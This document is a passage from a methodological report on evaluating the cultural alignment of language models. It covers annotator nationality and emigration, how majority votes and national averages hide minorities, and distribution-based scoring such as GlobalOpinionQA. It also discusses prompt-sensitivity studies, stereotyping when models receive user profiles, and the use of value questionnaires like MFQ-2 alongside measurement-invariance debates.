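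GPT-4's rules were about as accurate as the human ones, except for China, where the human rules scored slightly higher. GPT-4's rules were also less specific to the culture and less stereotypical. Liu and colleagues suggest that people take less care to avoid stereotypes about their own group and that GPT-4 may know less about each culture. Another possible explanation is that looking at a flag and describing a national festival led people to write about the most recognisable version of their country, whereas GPT-4 saw no such pictures.

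Living abroad affects the two main ratings differently. A rater judging whether a norm is specific to Iran has to know what people do elsewhere, so someone who has lived in both Iran and the United States is better placed than someone who has never left Iran. Judging whether a norm is accurate today requires recent experience of Iran, which some raters may lack because the rule admits people who moved away ten years ago. GPT-4 predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that society does not encourage young bachelors to live alone, but the human raters disagreed widely with one another. This could reflect real disagreement in Iran or the fact that raters left at different times.

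Emigration also complicates the comparison between countries, because the American annotators all lived in the United States while everyone in the other three groups had moved abroad. Differences between the American group and the rest may therefore come partly from migration. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that living abroad could have affected the judgements. Recruiting emigrants is defensible for a study of which norms people find distinctive, and for Iran, where Western platforms can hardly recruit, the realistic alternative may have been no data. But emigrants' judgements are weaker evidence for claims about how accurately GPT-4 describes present-day China or Iran.

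### Minorities and the majority vote

One of the rules in this study was "It is terrible to kill cows for human consumption". Four Indian raters scored its accuracy 4, 5, 4 and 2 out of 5, and all four called it a stereotype. The average of 3.75 suggests that the rule describes an Indian norm fairly accurately. But many Indian Muslims and Christians eat beef, as do some Dalits, members of castes long treated as untouchable. For them, the rule describes what some of their neighbours believe. We can't tell from the scores whether the rater who gave a 2 belonged to one of these groups.

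Small panels often contain no member of a minority. The Scheduled Castes, the official category that covers most Dalits, made up about a sixth of India's population in the 2011 census. A random group of three Indians would include none of them 58% of the time, and annotators are not chosen at random, since they need fluent English and a computer. *GENDIS* had three annotators for India. It omits their sensitive characteristics because readers might otherwise identify them, so nobody can check which castes or religions were represented. Its Nigerian team listed English, Hausa and Yoruba among its languages, but not Igbo, the language of another of the country's largest ethnic groups.

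Including minorities does not help much if the dataset keeps only the majority's answer. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* gave each post one label per country, decided by a majority vote of five annotators. Suppose a post insults a group that makes up 20% of a country, and 90% of that group but only 20% of everyone else would call it hateful. That is 34% of the population, but a majority vote of five randomly chosen annotators would label the post hateful only 22% of the time.

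Recruiting more people makes this worse. With 101 random annotators, the chance of a "hateful" label falls below one in a thousand. A larger panel estimates the majority's view more reliably, and the majority does not find the post hateful, so the national label is less likely to match the view of most of the people the post insults. Keeping the full count would preserve the 34%, but only separate counts for each group would show the gap between 90% and 20%.

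Country labels can underrepresent diasporas in both the country of origin and the country of residence. A panel of residents of Pakistan excludes a British woman of Pakistani descent, and in a British panel the majority's answers can outweigh hers. It is hard to say in advance whether either label fits her, and researchers can't find out from a dataset that stores only one country per person.

Averages, like votes, can hide what minorities prefer. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting 100 Americans from PRISM choose one language model for everybody. Compared with a representative panel, an all-White panel tended to choose a model that suited the whole American sample slightly better on average but suited non-White participants worse, so a developer who looked only at the national average would have preferred the all-White panel.

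## What goes wrong when AI models are scored against national averages?

A national average can hide minorities from a developer who is choosing a model. It also hides them when it is the target a model has to match, as it is in most tests of cultural alignment. The result depends on whether the researcher keeps only the country's average answer to each survey question or the share of people who chose each option.

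### How GlobalOpinionQA scores a model

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, used the share of each country's respondents who chose each answer, rather than only a national average. Their dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. They put the questions to an Anthropic chatbot model and recorded the probability it gave to each option. For each country, they measured how similar these probabilities were to the respondents' shares, then averaged the similarity over all questions.

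Their measure of similarity is one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, which compares each distribution with the midpoint between them. If *P* is the model's distribution, *Q* the country's, and *M* the average of the two for each option, then

distance = √(½ KL(*P*, *M*) + ½ KL(*Q*, *M*))

Here KL(*P*, *M*) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over all options of *P* × log(*P* ÷ *M*). With base-2 logarithms, the distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no option in common, so the similarity runs from 1 down to 0.

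The model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. But Americans' answers were still far more divided than the model's. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose the economy, while the model gave that option a probability of 1.35%.

Durmus and colleagues call averaging within a country a simplifying assumption, and write that it is unclear what to do when the people of a country disagree. Their measure does reflect disagreement, since an evenly divided country has a different distribution of answers from a unanimous one. But a user usually sees a single answer, so the measure can't determine what a chatbot should tell someone from a divided country.

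### Opposite answers with the same average

Methods that place a model on a map of country averages discard the share of people who gave each answer. Suppose half of a country's people answer 1 on a four-point question and the other half answer 4, so the national average is 2.5. A model that answers 2 half the time and 3 half the time also averages 2.5. The model matches the country exactly on the map, but its distribution similarity is zero because it never gives an answer that anyone in the country gave.

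The table compares this model with three others. Its last column gives the Wasserstein distance, another common measure. This is the average number of points the answers would have to move to turn the model's distribution into the country's.

| Model's answers | Average | Distribution similarity | Points the answers must move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half 2, half 3 | 2.5 | 0 | 1.0 |
| All four equally often | 2.5 | 0.44 | 0.5 |
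| Always 1 | 1.0 | 0.44 | 1.5 |
| Half 1, half 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 0 |

Comparing averages does not distinguish three of these models. The Jensen–Shannon measure does, but it gives the same score to a model that picks at random and one that always gives the answer chosen by half the country. It also ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered 1, a model that always answered 2 would score zero, the same as a model that always answered 4. The Wasserstein distance accounts for order, but it ranks the random model above the one that always gives half the country's answer.

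Researchers have not settled on one measure of how closely a model's answers match human answers. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, lists 25 studies that gave surveys to language models. Those that compared the answers with human data used eight kinds of measure, not counting rescaled versions. In his own tests of four small models, the gap between averages and the gap between distributions correlated at only 0.47. A model's rank for cultural alignment can therefore change with the measure used.

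### What a perfect match leaves unknown

The last model in the table reproduces the country's distribution perfectly, but a distribution records only how many people hold each view. Without information about which half of the country a user belongs to, the model will give that user's answer half the time and miss by three points the other half, an average error of 1.5 points. The model that answers only 2 or 3 also misses each person by 1.5 points on average. The two models are therefore equally far from the individuals they are supposed to resemble, even though the first has a similarity of 1 and the second a similarity of 0.

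National distributions also hide differences between subgroups. In a country with equal populations in the north and south, everyone in the north might answer 1 and everyone in the south 4, or each region might be evenly split between those answers. The national distribution would be the same in both cases. A model could match it while swapping the two regions' answers, and only scoring each region separately would reveal the mistake.

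Scoring each question separately also ignores how each person's answers are related. Suppose half of a population wants religion to play a larger role in society, and half thinks mothers of young children should stay at home. These may be the same people, or the two opinions may be unrelated. A model that matches both 50–50 splits gets a perfect score in either case.

Libovický built a measure of whether a model's answers to different questions correlate in the same way as people's. He calculated the correlation between every pair of questions among survey respondents, did the same for repeated runs of a model, and measured the distance between the two sets of correlations. The distance between human populations ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, with China and Iran the closest pair. A small Mistral model came closer than any other to Americans' answers when he scored the questions separately, but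 its correlations were 1.62 away from theirs. Its correlations were also stronger overall, which overstates how closely people's opinions are linked. The comparison is demanding because nobody had told the model to play a different person in each run, but researchers who treat repeated runs as a sample of respondents also assume that each run can stand in for a different person.

### Scores that change with the wording

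All of these comparisons assume that a model has settled answers to compare. Nguyen and Ahmad tested the assumption for the ten questions behind the map of values. They gave 12 models 30 versions of the accompanying instructions, which combined a neutral, friendly or combative tone with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". They also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. For each model and question they then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio (NSR):

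NSR = (spread across seeds + spread across wordings) ÷ spread between models

Each spread is a standard deviation. The denominator measures how much the models' average answers differ from one another. Nguyen and Ahmad call it the cultural signal, although it doesn't measure how much countries differ. A ratio above 1, which they count as a failure, means the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models.

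Of 117 valid model-question pairs, 49 (42%) failed, and in 14 the noise was more than twice the signal. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions, but the smaller GPT-4o-mini failed on only two. Three more pairs had no ratio because the model refused to answer, and two of those refusals were on questions about homosexuality and abortion. Changing only the tone moved one model 2.4 units on the map, a distance comparable to the gaps between countries.

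The 42% depends on some debatable choices. Suppose a model's answers have a standard deviation of 0.5 across seeds and 1.0 across wordings, and the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1.2. Nguyen and Ahmad add the first two figures because that is stricter, which gives a ratio of 1.5/1.2, or 1.25, so the pair fails. If the two kinds of noise are independent, however, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of their squares, about 1.12, and the pair passes at 0.93. The result also depends on which models they tested, since adding a model with unusual answers would widen the spread between models and lower the ratio for the rest. Someone who wants to know whether a model is closer to Egypt or to Japan would do better to compare the noise with the distance between those countries' averages.

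A score must be reliable before it can be valid, because noise limits how closely it can track anything. If noise accounts for half of the variance in the models' single answers, the expected correlation between those answers and culture, or any other quantity, cannot exceed the square root of 0.5, or 0.71. Averaging over many wordings raises this limit but doesn't make the answers a measure of culture. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, GPT-4o and three other models gave the maximum answer of 10 every time. These answers are perfectly reliable, but they could reflect values like those of the Dutch or a trained habit of avoiding offence. It is also unclear whether such questions measure culture even in people.

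Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, had already found unstable scores in five leading models of the time. They used 180 questions from GlobalOpinionQA and changed only the format, by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the option's text. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the same data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

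Khan and colleagues also revisited a report that GPT-4o places different values on the lives of people from different countries. GPT-4o ranked nationalities when it had to state a preference, but when they added a neutral option, it chose that option in every comparison. The apparent ranking depended on a question format that gave the model no way to value the lives equally.

Two of their other results need more caution. When they asked models to answer as people from a particular country, the distance between models and countries was 6.1 times the distance between countries with one prompt, and 1.9 times with an automatically optimised one. Part of this gap may arise because the human figures seem to be country averages, which lie closer together than single answers do. They also grouped countries using only a few of Hofstede's dimensions, and the groups barely resembled those based on all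 six. But this happened with the human scores too, so it is a warning about extrapolating from a few national scores rather than a failing of the models. Khan and colleagues write that their results do not make such evaluations "fundamentally invalid".

Newer models still have the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed Nguyen and Ahmad's test on only one question, yet 25 of 29 rewordings changed its answer about homosexuality. Scores also depend on how researchers collect the answers. Libovický had the small Mistral model reason before answering, and compared random samples of its answers with its single most probable response. The mean squared difference from Americans' averages was 0.022 for the samples and 0.188 for the single response. For comparison, the difference between Germany and Iran is 0.069.

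### What happens when a model adapts to a group

When a model's answers differ greatly from a group's, developers often tell the model who the user is. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, tested whether this brings the model's answers closer to the individual's or only to the group's. They drew 1,000 respondents from the World Values Survey and asked seven models 55 of its questions, five on each of 11 topics. The models answered once with no information about the person and once with a profile giving age, education, occupation, continent, socio-economic status and immigration status. The profile did not name a country, so the study concerns demographic groups in general rather than nationality.

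Zhong and colleagues measured alignment as the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. To measure the loss of individuality, they calculated a homogenisation rate, which is the share of people for whom the model's answers were closer than their own to the median answers of their group. A group was everyone who shared an attribute, such as an age band, and the rate was averaged over the six attributes.

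In a third condition, the models read a conversation about careers or investments instead of a profile. A simulated user had written the conversation to fit the person's background. The table shows results for four of the models, averaged over the two kinds of conversation.

| Model | Alignment, no information | Alignment, profile | Alignment, conversation | Homogenisation, profile | Homogenisation, conversation |
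|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.510 | 0.494 | 0.493 | 28% | 20% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.336 | 0.605 | 0.540 | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.584 | 0.613 | 0.557 | 81% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.558 | 0.617 | 0.599 | 83% | 72% |

Profiles improved alignment for five of the seven models, by between 0.03 and 0.27. The same five had homogenisation rates of 55 to 83%. To check that the demographic groups were responsible for these rates, Zhong and colleagues shuffled the group labels 10,000 times. The real labels gave significantly higher rates than the shuffled ones for all five models on all six attributes. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models gained accuracy by stereotyping, replacing the person with a typical member of the group.

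Zhong and colleagues compare the homogenisation rate with a human baseline of 50%, but that baseline follows from the definition, because either of two random members of a group is equally likely to be closer to its centre. Good guessing would also produce a high rate. A statistician who knew only someone's age and education, and always gave that group's median answers, would score close to 100%. The profile contains only six demographic facts about the person, so the fault lies less with the model than with expecting those facts to reveal an individual's values.

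Another of their measures gives stronger evidence of stereotyping. Five of the seven models exaggerated the differences between demographic groups' answers, which accurate guesses would not do. Durmus and colleagues had found an example when they asked their model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults. It gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 74% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. In the survey, about 31% of Russians chose "morally unacceptable" and 42% chose "morally acceptable". Americans were as likely as Russians to call it unacceptable.

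A low homogenisation rate doesn't show that a model respects individuals, because random answers would also be far from the group's centre. Simulated conversations lowered the rate for all seven models, from an average of 66% to 44%. Zhong and colleagues found a similar movement away from group averages in three of four models when they used 80 real conversations from PRISM. But four of the seven models, including GPT-5.1, were less aligned with the person after a simulated conversation than with no information at all, even though they had moved away from the group.

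Training a model on survey answers can also flatten the differences between its answers for different countries. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, trained six small models on World Values Survey data from 14 countries, then asked them to answer as particular respondents. Training raised the models' alignment scores, which run from 0 to 100 and give partial credit for near misses, by up to 11.9 points. But diversity, the average difference between a model's answers for people in different countries, fell from at least 17.5 to less than 11. Real respondents from different countries differed by 37.9.

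This is partly because of how the score treats near misses. Suppose a country's people are spread evenly across the four answers to a question. A model that reproduces this spread misses each person by 1.25 points on average, while one that always answers 2 misses by only 1. The score therefore rewards a model for giving everyone a middling answer. On the same scale, a random person from another country, used as a stand-in for a respondent, would score about 62. One trained version of Mistral scored 70, and its answers for people in different countries differed by just 5. It predicted individuals better than a random foreigner could, even though it gave almost the same answers for people from Nigeria and New Zealand.

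A model's average score across countries can also improve while its scores for some countries get worse. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some prompts brought models closer to the map of values on average but moved them further from particular countries or regions.

### What national averages can still reveal

Researchers can still use national data to find out whether models tilt towards some countries. Errors that vary between models and questions largely cancel out over many of them, just as individual differences do in a national average. Nguyen and Ahmad had doubts about the models' exact positions, but they found that all ten models they could place, including four Chinese ones, landed in the half of the map that emphasises self-expression. The friendly and combative tones pushed the models further in that direction on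 average, so the choice of tone does not explain the tilt.

*LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) tested whether English prompts explain this, since models might adopt the outlook of English speakers when prompted in English. It put 63 survey questions, in 11 languages, to ten models from the United States, Europe and China. Whatever the language, the models were closest to the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Telling a model in English to answer as a person from a given country brought its answers closer to that country's values than asking in the country's language did, and doing both was no better than the English instruction alone. The comparison covered only 11 countries, so the models could be closer still to a country it left out.

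*Clash of Languages* (2026) found that the position models treat as politically neutral shifts with the language of the prompt. These shifts did not correlate significantly with the values of each language's speakers on any of 11 topics. However, the study covered only 16 languages, so a correlation had to reach about 0.5 to be significant, even before correcting for testing many topics. The study could easily have missed a moderate link.

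Researchers also have to rule out statistical explanations for a model's apparent tilt toward a country. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) examined 43 models and found that they mostly seemed to resemble the groups whose answers were most evenly spread. For example, a model that picks at random among four options has a distribution similarity of 1 with a country whose people spread evenly over the options, 0.44 with a country split evenly between options 1 and 4, and 0.26 with a unanimous country. It would appear to share the values of the most divided country, even though its random answers don't reflect any values.

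Scores can also mislead when a model gives middling answers for every country. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that when models answered for different countries, their scores clustered near the middle of almost all of Hofstede's dimensions. A country whose own scores are middling will then seem well represented, even if the model has learned nothing specific about it.

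The best recent evidence comes from *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026), which addresses several of these objections by comparing models with individuals. It scored ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on how close their most frequent answers came to those of each of 50,116 people in 30 countries who took the European Social Survey. On average, Swedes were closest to the models and Bulgarians furthest, with a gap of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about half a point on a six-point question.

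Sweden and Bulgaria differ in education, income and religion, which could have produced the gap. Wightman and colleagues therefore reweighted each country's respondents to have roughly the same mix of backgrounds as the whole sample, and the differences between countries hardly changed. A preference for middle answers did not explain the main pattern either, though it may have affected the results for Claude Opus 4.7 and one Mistral model. All the prompts were in English. The tilt appears in more than one survey. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) found that models simulate some countries' values more accurately than others' with the World Values Survey, and found much the same inequalities with the International Social Survey Programme.

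Country alone explained between 7% and 28% of the variation in how close individuals were to a model, at least as much as 15 social and demographic characteristics together. When Wightman and colleagues considered only Schwartz's questions about abstract values, country explained much less for most models. Country and the 15 characteristics combined explained between 28% and 43%, because the models tilted towards some people within countries as well as towards some countries. People with more education and more comfortable incomes were closer to the models than others in their country, and Muslims were further away than any other group in the comparison. A developer could therefore raise a model's score for Bulgaria by making it agree more with Bulgarian graduates, and the national figure would not show that the model was no closer to other Bulgarians.

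## Can value questionnaires replace nationality?

A model's closeness to Bulgaria's average does not show which Bulgarians it resembles, and knowing that an annotator is Bulgarian reveals just as little about that person's values. A researcher who wants to know annotators' values can measure them directly by giving each annotator a value questionnaire, then relate the annotators' labels to their scores instead of their nationalities. Two annotators with the same scores then count as alike even if they live on different continents.

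### What the questionnaires ask

In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), Atari, Haidt and colleagues developed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2), which Davani and colleagues used in their study of offensive comments. They started with 116 statements and tested successive versions in the United States, India, Iran, Ecuador and China. They then used a survey of 3,902 people in 19 other countries to choose the final 36. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 ("does not describe me at all") to 5 ("describes me extremely well"). The questionnaire produces six scores, each the average of six answers.

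| Score | Concern | Sample statement |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Avoiding harm to others | "Everyone should try to comfort people who are going through something hard" |
| Equality | Equal treatment and equal outcomes | "Our society would have fewer problems if people had the same income" |
| Proportionality | Reward according to merit | "I think people who are more hardworking should end up with more money" |
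| Loyalty | Standing by one's own group | "It upsets me when people have no loyalty to their country" |
| Authority | Respect for leaders and traditions | "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue" |
| Purity | Avoiding bodily and spiritual contamination | "I believe chastity is an important virtue" |

Schwartz's Portrait Values Questionnaire measures his ten types of value. Each portrait describes a person in a sentence or two, for example someone who likes to be creative and do things in an original way, and respondents choose one of six answers to say how much this person is like them. The original version has 40 portraits, the European Social Survey uses 21, and a later version has 57 and distinguishes 19 values. Schwartz's older questionnaire, as *Community Collectivism* (Akkuş, Postmes and Stroebe, 2017) describes it, asked people to rate how important abstract values were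 "as a guiding principle in my life".

At a rough estimate of five to ten seconds per item, the MFQ-2 takes about three to six minutes, the 21 portraits two to four, and the 57 portraits five to ten, though slow readers will need longer. Five minutes for each of the 4,309 participants in D3CODE would add about 360 hours of paid time, while recording their countries would add almost none.

### How scores enter an analysis

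The simplest way to use a score is as a predictor in a regression, which can show whether people with higher Care scores give higher offence ratings. Davani and colleagues found a small effect of this kind within countries. They also used the scores to explain differences between regions, using mediation analysis, which tests whether regions differ in Care, whether Care predicts ratings, and how much of the regional difference in ratings Care accounts for. They report significant mediation for Care and Purity, but the effects were only about 0.03 and 0.01 points, while the highest and lowest regions were 0.39 points apart. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after rating the comments, so reading dozens of insults could have affected their answers about compassion. Mediation analysis assumes that values influence ratings and not the reverse.

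Scores can also define groups, as with the six moral clusters in *D3CODE*. People in one cluster, mostly from the Indian, Arab and sub-Saharan African regions, agreed strongly with all six kinds of statement. People in another, mostly living in Western Europe, Oceania or the Sinosphere, agreed least with most kinds. These clusters may reflect how much people care about morality, but they may also reflect how readily people agree with any statement, a habit psychologists call a response style.

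### Equal values, different scores

Suppose people in countries A and B hold exactly the same views, but people in B avoid extreme answers, choosing 4 instead of 5 and 2 instead of 1. The table shows how this affects the answers to three statements.

| Statement | Share answering 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in A | Average in A | Average in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular | 0%, 0%, 20%, 30%, 50% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
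| Divisive | 20% each | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Unpopular | 50%, 30%, 20%, 0%, 0% | 1.7 | 2.2 |

If the popular statement is about compassion and the unpopular one is about chastity, B appears less caring than A and more concerned with purity. Each difference is half a point, which is larger than the gap between the two countries in the example at the start of this report.

The response style also distorts how strongly values seem to predict ratings. Suppose each real step on the popular statement raises a person's offence ratings by 0.14 points in both countries. In B, people with real positions of 4 and 5 give the same answer, so a regression would estimate the effect at about 0.23 points per step.

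Researchers look for such problems by testing measurement invariance, the condition that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in every group. The usual model of an answer is

answer = intercept + loading × value + error

The loading is how much the answer rises when the underlying value rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer expected from someone who scores zero on that value. Tests usually go through three levels, each stricter than the last.

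| Level | What must be the same in every country | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which statements belong to which value | Saying that the values have the same structure |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Comparing how a value relates to something else, such as offence ratings |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Comparing countries' averages |

Temperature scales show the difference between the last two levels. Celsius and kelvin have degrees of the same size but different zeros. Someone who reads one city's temperature in Celsius and another's in kelvin can compare how much each has warmed since the morning, but can't tell from the raw numbers which is warmer now.

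Davani and colleagues estimate the effect of a person's distance from the national Care average, which requires only that the questionnaire's loadings be equal across countries. They also estimate the effect of the average itself, which requires equal intercepts as well. Pooling raw scores from all countries to form moral clusters has the same requirement.

### How the MFQ-2 fares

Exact scalar invariance is rare when a study covers many countries. Atari and colleagues therefore used a more lenient method called alignment, which accepts a score as comparable if no more than 25% of its loadings or intercepts differ between countries. The loadings were the same everywhere for every score except Purity, where 2.6% differed. The share of intercepts that differed was 5.3% for Care, 11.4% for Proportionality, 16.7% for Authority, 21.9% for Equality, 24.6% for Loyalty and 39.5% for Purity, so only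 Purity failed. Each score has 114 intercepts, from six statements in 19 countries, and Loyalty would have failed if one more had differed.

Some statements in the questionnaire also don't fit neatly under its six labels. A Loyalty statement about sports teams and a Purity statement about treating the body as a temple each correlated more strongly with the Authority score than with the score for their own label. The temple statement also varied more between countries than any other Purity statement.

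These results are still an improvement. The original questionnaire performed poorly outside Western countries, according to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures. But few other teams have tested the new one. *Inspecting the factors of individualizing and binding moral value orientation* (2025) found that it measured the same thing in men and women training as teachers in Ghana. This does not show that Ghanaian scores are comparable with those from other countries. Musa, Müller and Hopp have published a plan for testing a German version, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (2026), but no results yet.

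Only seven of the 21 countries in D3CODE were among the 19 in the alignment test. In five of those seven, people answered in Spanish, Arabic or Japanese for the test, but D3CODE was in English. The test therefore gives limited assurance about D3CODE's scores.

Passing the test does not rule out a response style either. A test could detect the one in the example above because the popular and unpopular statements moved in opposite directions. But if all six statements behind a score are popular, their averages fall together, which looks the same in the model as a population that cares less about the value.

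Japan may be an example of this. It had the lowest average of the 19 countries on five of the six scores, including both Equality and Proportionality, which are rival ideas of fairness. On Care, Japan averaged 3.03 and Egypt 4.38. A standard remedy with Schwartz's questionnaires is to subtract each person's average across all items, which leaves only their priorities. Egypt's average across the six scores was 4.18 and Japan's was 2.73, so Care is 0.20 above that average in Egypt and 0.30 above it in Japan. Subtracting these averages turns Egypt's 1.35-point lead on Care into a 0.10-point lead for Japan.

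Neither figure is simply correct. Subtracting the average removes a habit of agreeing, but it would also remove any real difference in how much people care about morality overall. Reverse-worded statements could help separate the two, because someone who agrees with everything would contradict themselves. The MFQ-2 has none, so agreeing with any of its 36 statements raises a score.

How much country seems to matter depends on which score is used and which countries are included. The averages and spreads that Atari and colleagues report imply that about 14% of the variation in Care scores is between countries, but only about 7% without Japan. Purity has the largest between-country share of the six scores, at about 30%, but its averages are also the least comparable across countries.

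### The dispute over non-invariance

Some of the most widely used scores from the World Values Survey have fared worse. Rudnev, a methodologist, notes in *Is measurement invariance just a nonsense?* (2016) that few researchers had tested the survey's index of self-expression values, which is closely related to one axis of the cultural map. Alemán and Woods tested it in 2015 and concluded that it was not generally comparable across countries. Rudnev and a colleague had tried a similar test, but the countries differed so much that the statistical models failed to reach a solution.

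Christian Welzel, who helped develop the index, rejected this way of judging it. In a reply that Rudnev (2016) published as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*, he objected that focusing on internal coherence leads scholars to discard measures with "meaningful, important and powerful" links to other variables. If a country's score predicts what it should, he sees little reason to worry that the index's items correlate differently from country to country.

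In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) showed mathematically that much non-invariance arises because answer scales have a top and a bottom and countries have different averages. For example, if half of a country's people say yes to each of two yes-or-no questions, the answers can correlate perfectly. In a country where 98% say yes to the first question and half say yes to the second, the correlation cannot exceed 0.14, because almost everyone gives the same answer to the first. The questions would then fail a test of invariance, even if people in both countries understood them in the same way. Welzel and colleagues also found that non-invariance made no difference to how well country scores tracked other variables.

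This argument shows that a failed test does not prove misunderstanding, but it does not show that the scores are comparable. In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) argue that several of the argument's key claims are conceptually and statistically wrong. One dispute with Welzel and colleagues is over what a value score is. On the usual view, a person's underlying value causes their answers, so the answers should correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat the score more like a cost-of-living index, whose components need not correlate. Meuleman and colleagues find too little theory to support that choice.

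In *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) agree that a narrow use of invariance tests can mislead, but point out that results can fit a theory and still be biased. For instance, if people in rich countries tend to avoid strong agreement, a score that reflected only response style would correlate with wealth, education and democracy, and so would look like a successful measure of values. In *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) reply by restating the mathematical case with a proof.

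Some evidence suggests that response style does not cause most of the differences between countries. Smith and Bond describe a measure of collectivism that offers only three answers, which leaves less room for habits such as avoiding extremes. Its country averages correlated with those of earlier measures at between 0.70 and 0.89. This supports the rough order of countries on collectivism, but not the size of the gap between any two.

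*The Mismeasure of Culture* argues that invariance testing grew out of concern for fairness when institutions select individuals, and is seldom appropriate for comparing societies. This defence is of limited use for replacing the country label, because a questionnaire for annotators is meant to describe individuals, perhaps to decide whose ratings should count or how a chatbot should treat a user. Those uses resemble selection, so the questionnaire should meet the stricter standard of invariance testing. Welzel's evidence concerns national averages, which can predict national outcomes while misplacing individuals.

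### What values leave out

Even a questionnaire that passed every test could hide differences between countries, because people may judge themselves against their compatriots. Fischer and Schwartz ruled this out as the explanation for the small differences between countries in their data, but they were not studying the MFQ-2. If everyone judged themselves only against their compatriots, all countries would have the same average, and no study could find an effect of a country's values, however strong. Comparisons between people in the same country would still be valid.

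A person's stated values may also be a poor predictor of how they label comments. Within a typical country in the 19-country survey, Care scores had a standard deviation of about 0.75 points. If the spread is similar in D3CODE, Care scores explain only about 2% of the variation in how harshly annotators rate, which is less than the annotators' country explains, and country is itself a weak predictor.

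Questionnaires about personal values may fall short because people often act on what those around them value rather than on their own values. Akkuş and colleagues built a questionnaire on loyalty, honour, hierarchy and personal agency that asks both "What do *you* value?" and "What does your *community* value?", where community means the family and the network of families around it. They tested it on groups of between 111 and 465 people. Most lived in the Netherlands, including people of Turkish and Surinamese descent and orthodox Protestants, whom a label for country of residence would not tell apart. The scale distinguished the cultural groups and predicted later voting better than the usual measures of personal individualism and collectivism did. Nobody seems to have tried it on annotators, but they could be asked what their family would find offensive, which they probably know better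 than what their nation would. Akkuş and colleagues cite research that found popular ideas of national character to be unfounded stereotypes.

Culture also includes knowledge and practice, which value scores do not measure. An annotator may care about harm and still fail to recognize a slur. Asking annotators whether they understood a comment is not enough to measure that knowledge. In *D3CODE*, participants in North America, Oceania and Western Europe said they did not understand about 6% of the English comments, compared with 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Sinosphere. It seems unlikely that North Americans found English comments harder to follow than people in China and Japan did. They may have been more willing to admit confusion.

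Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, go further and argue that survey answers are the wrong target for cultural alignment. They criticize studies that score models against the World Values Survey or Hofstede's dimensions, sometimes separately by class and education. They say that what a group regards as its own culture often has nothing to do with class or education. For example, people in Portugal love fado, a traditional style of song, whatever their schooling. They also object that a model scored this way can match at most one culture.

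One proposal replaces survey answers with factual questions that anyone who grew up and went to school in a place could answer, phrased as people there would ask them. Nine students wrote 327 such questions about Portugal without naming the country, such as who the first king was. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 36% right, and 78% when prompted to assume a Portuguese context. On a Portuguese version of BLEnD, where the questions name the country, the same prompt left the score almost unchanged at about 55%. Evidently the model could answer many questions about Portugal but did not, by default, treat questions written in European Portuguese as being about Portugal.

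The fado example shows that surveys miss part of culture, but it doesn't show that values lie outside culture. If all classes share a taste, a survey would show no class difference in it. The objection that a model can match only one culture applies to its default answers, since a prompt can ask for another country's values just as it can ask for Portuguese facts. Branco and colleagues are right that a model could reproduce Portugal's survey answers without any knowledge of life there. But their alternative misses values, because a model could name every Portuguese king and still misjudge what offends people in Portugal. It also relies on the country label, since the country's schools make the answers common knowledge.

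The last objection is that a score describes one person, whereas a culture has to be shared. Averaging scores by country does not make them shared, and some features of a group do not appear in any individual's score. Atari and colleagues found that people in the United Arab Emirates who valued Equality also tended to value Proportionality, with a correlation of 0.47, while in Belgium the two were unrelated. Researchers can find such patterns only by looking across many people, so they must first decide whom to group.

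### What the scores add to a country label

Questionnaires are most useful for describing differences among people with the same country label. These comparisons need the weakest assumptions and cover most of the variation in values. The scores also reflect influences that cross borders, such as religion. In the 19-country survey, Purity averaged 3.94 among Muslims, 3.21 among Christians and 2.45 among people without a religion, so a country's average Purity score depends heavily on its religious mix.

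A questionnaire can also show whether a company's annotators are unusual for their country. The European Social Survey gives Schwartz's 21 portraits to representative samples, so a company could give its Polish annotators the same items and compare their answers with those of the Polish sample. Country labels and quotas for age and gender cannot show that a panel is unusually secular for its age.

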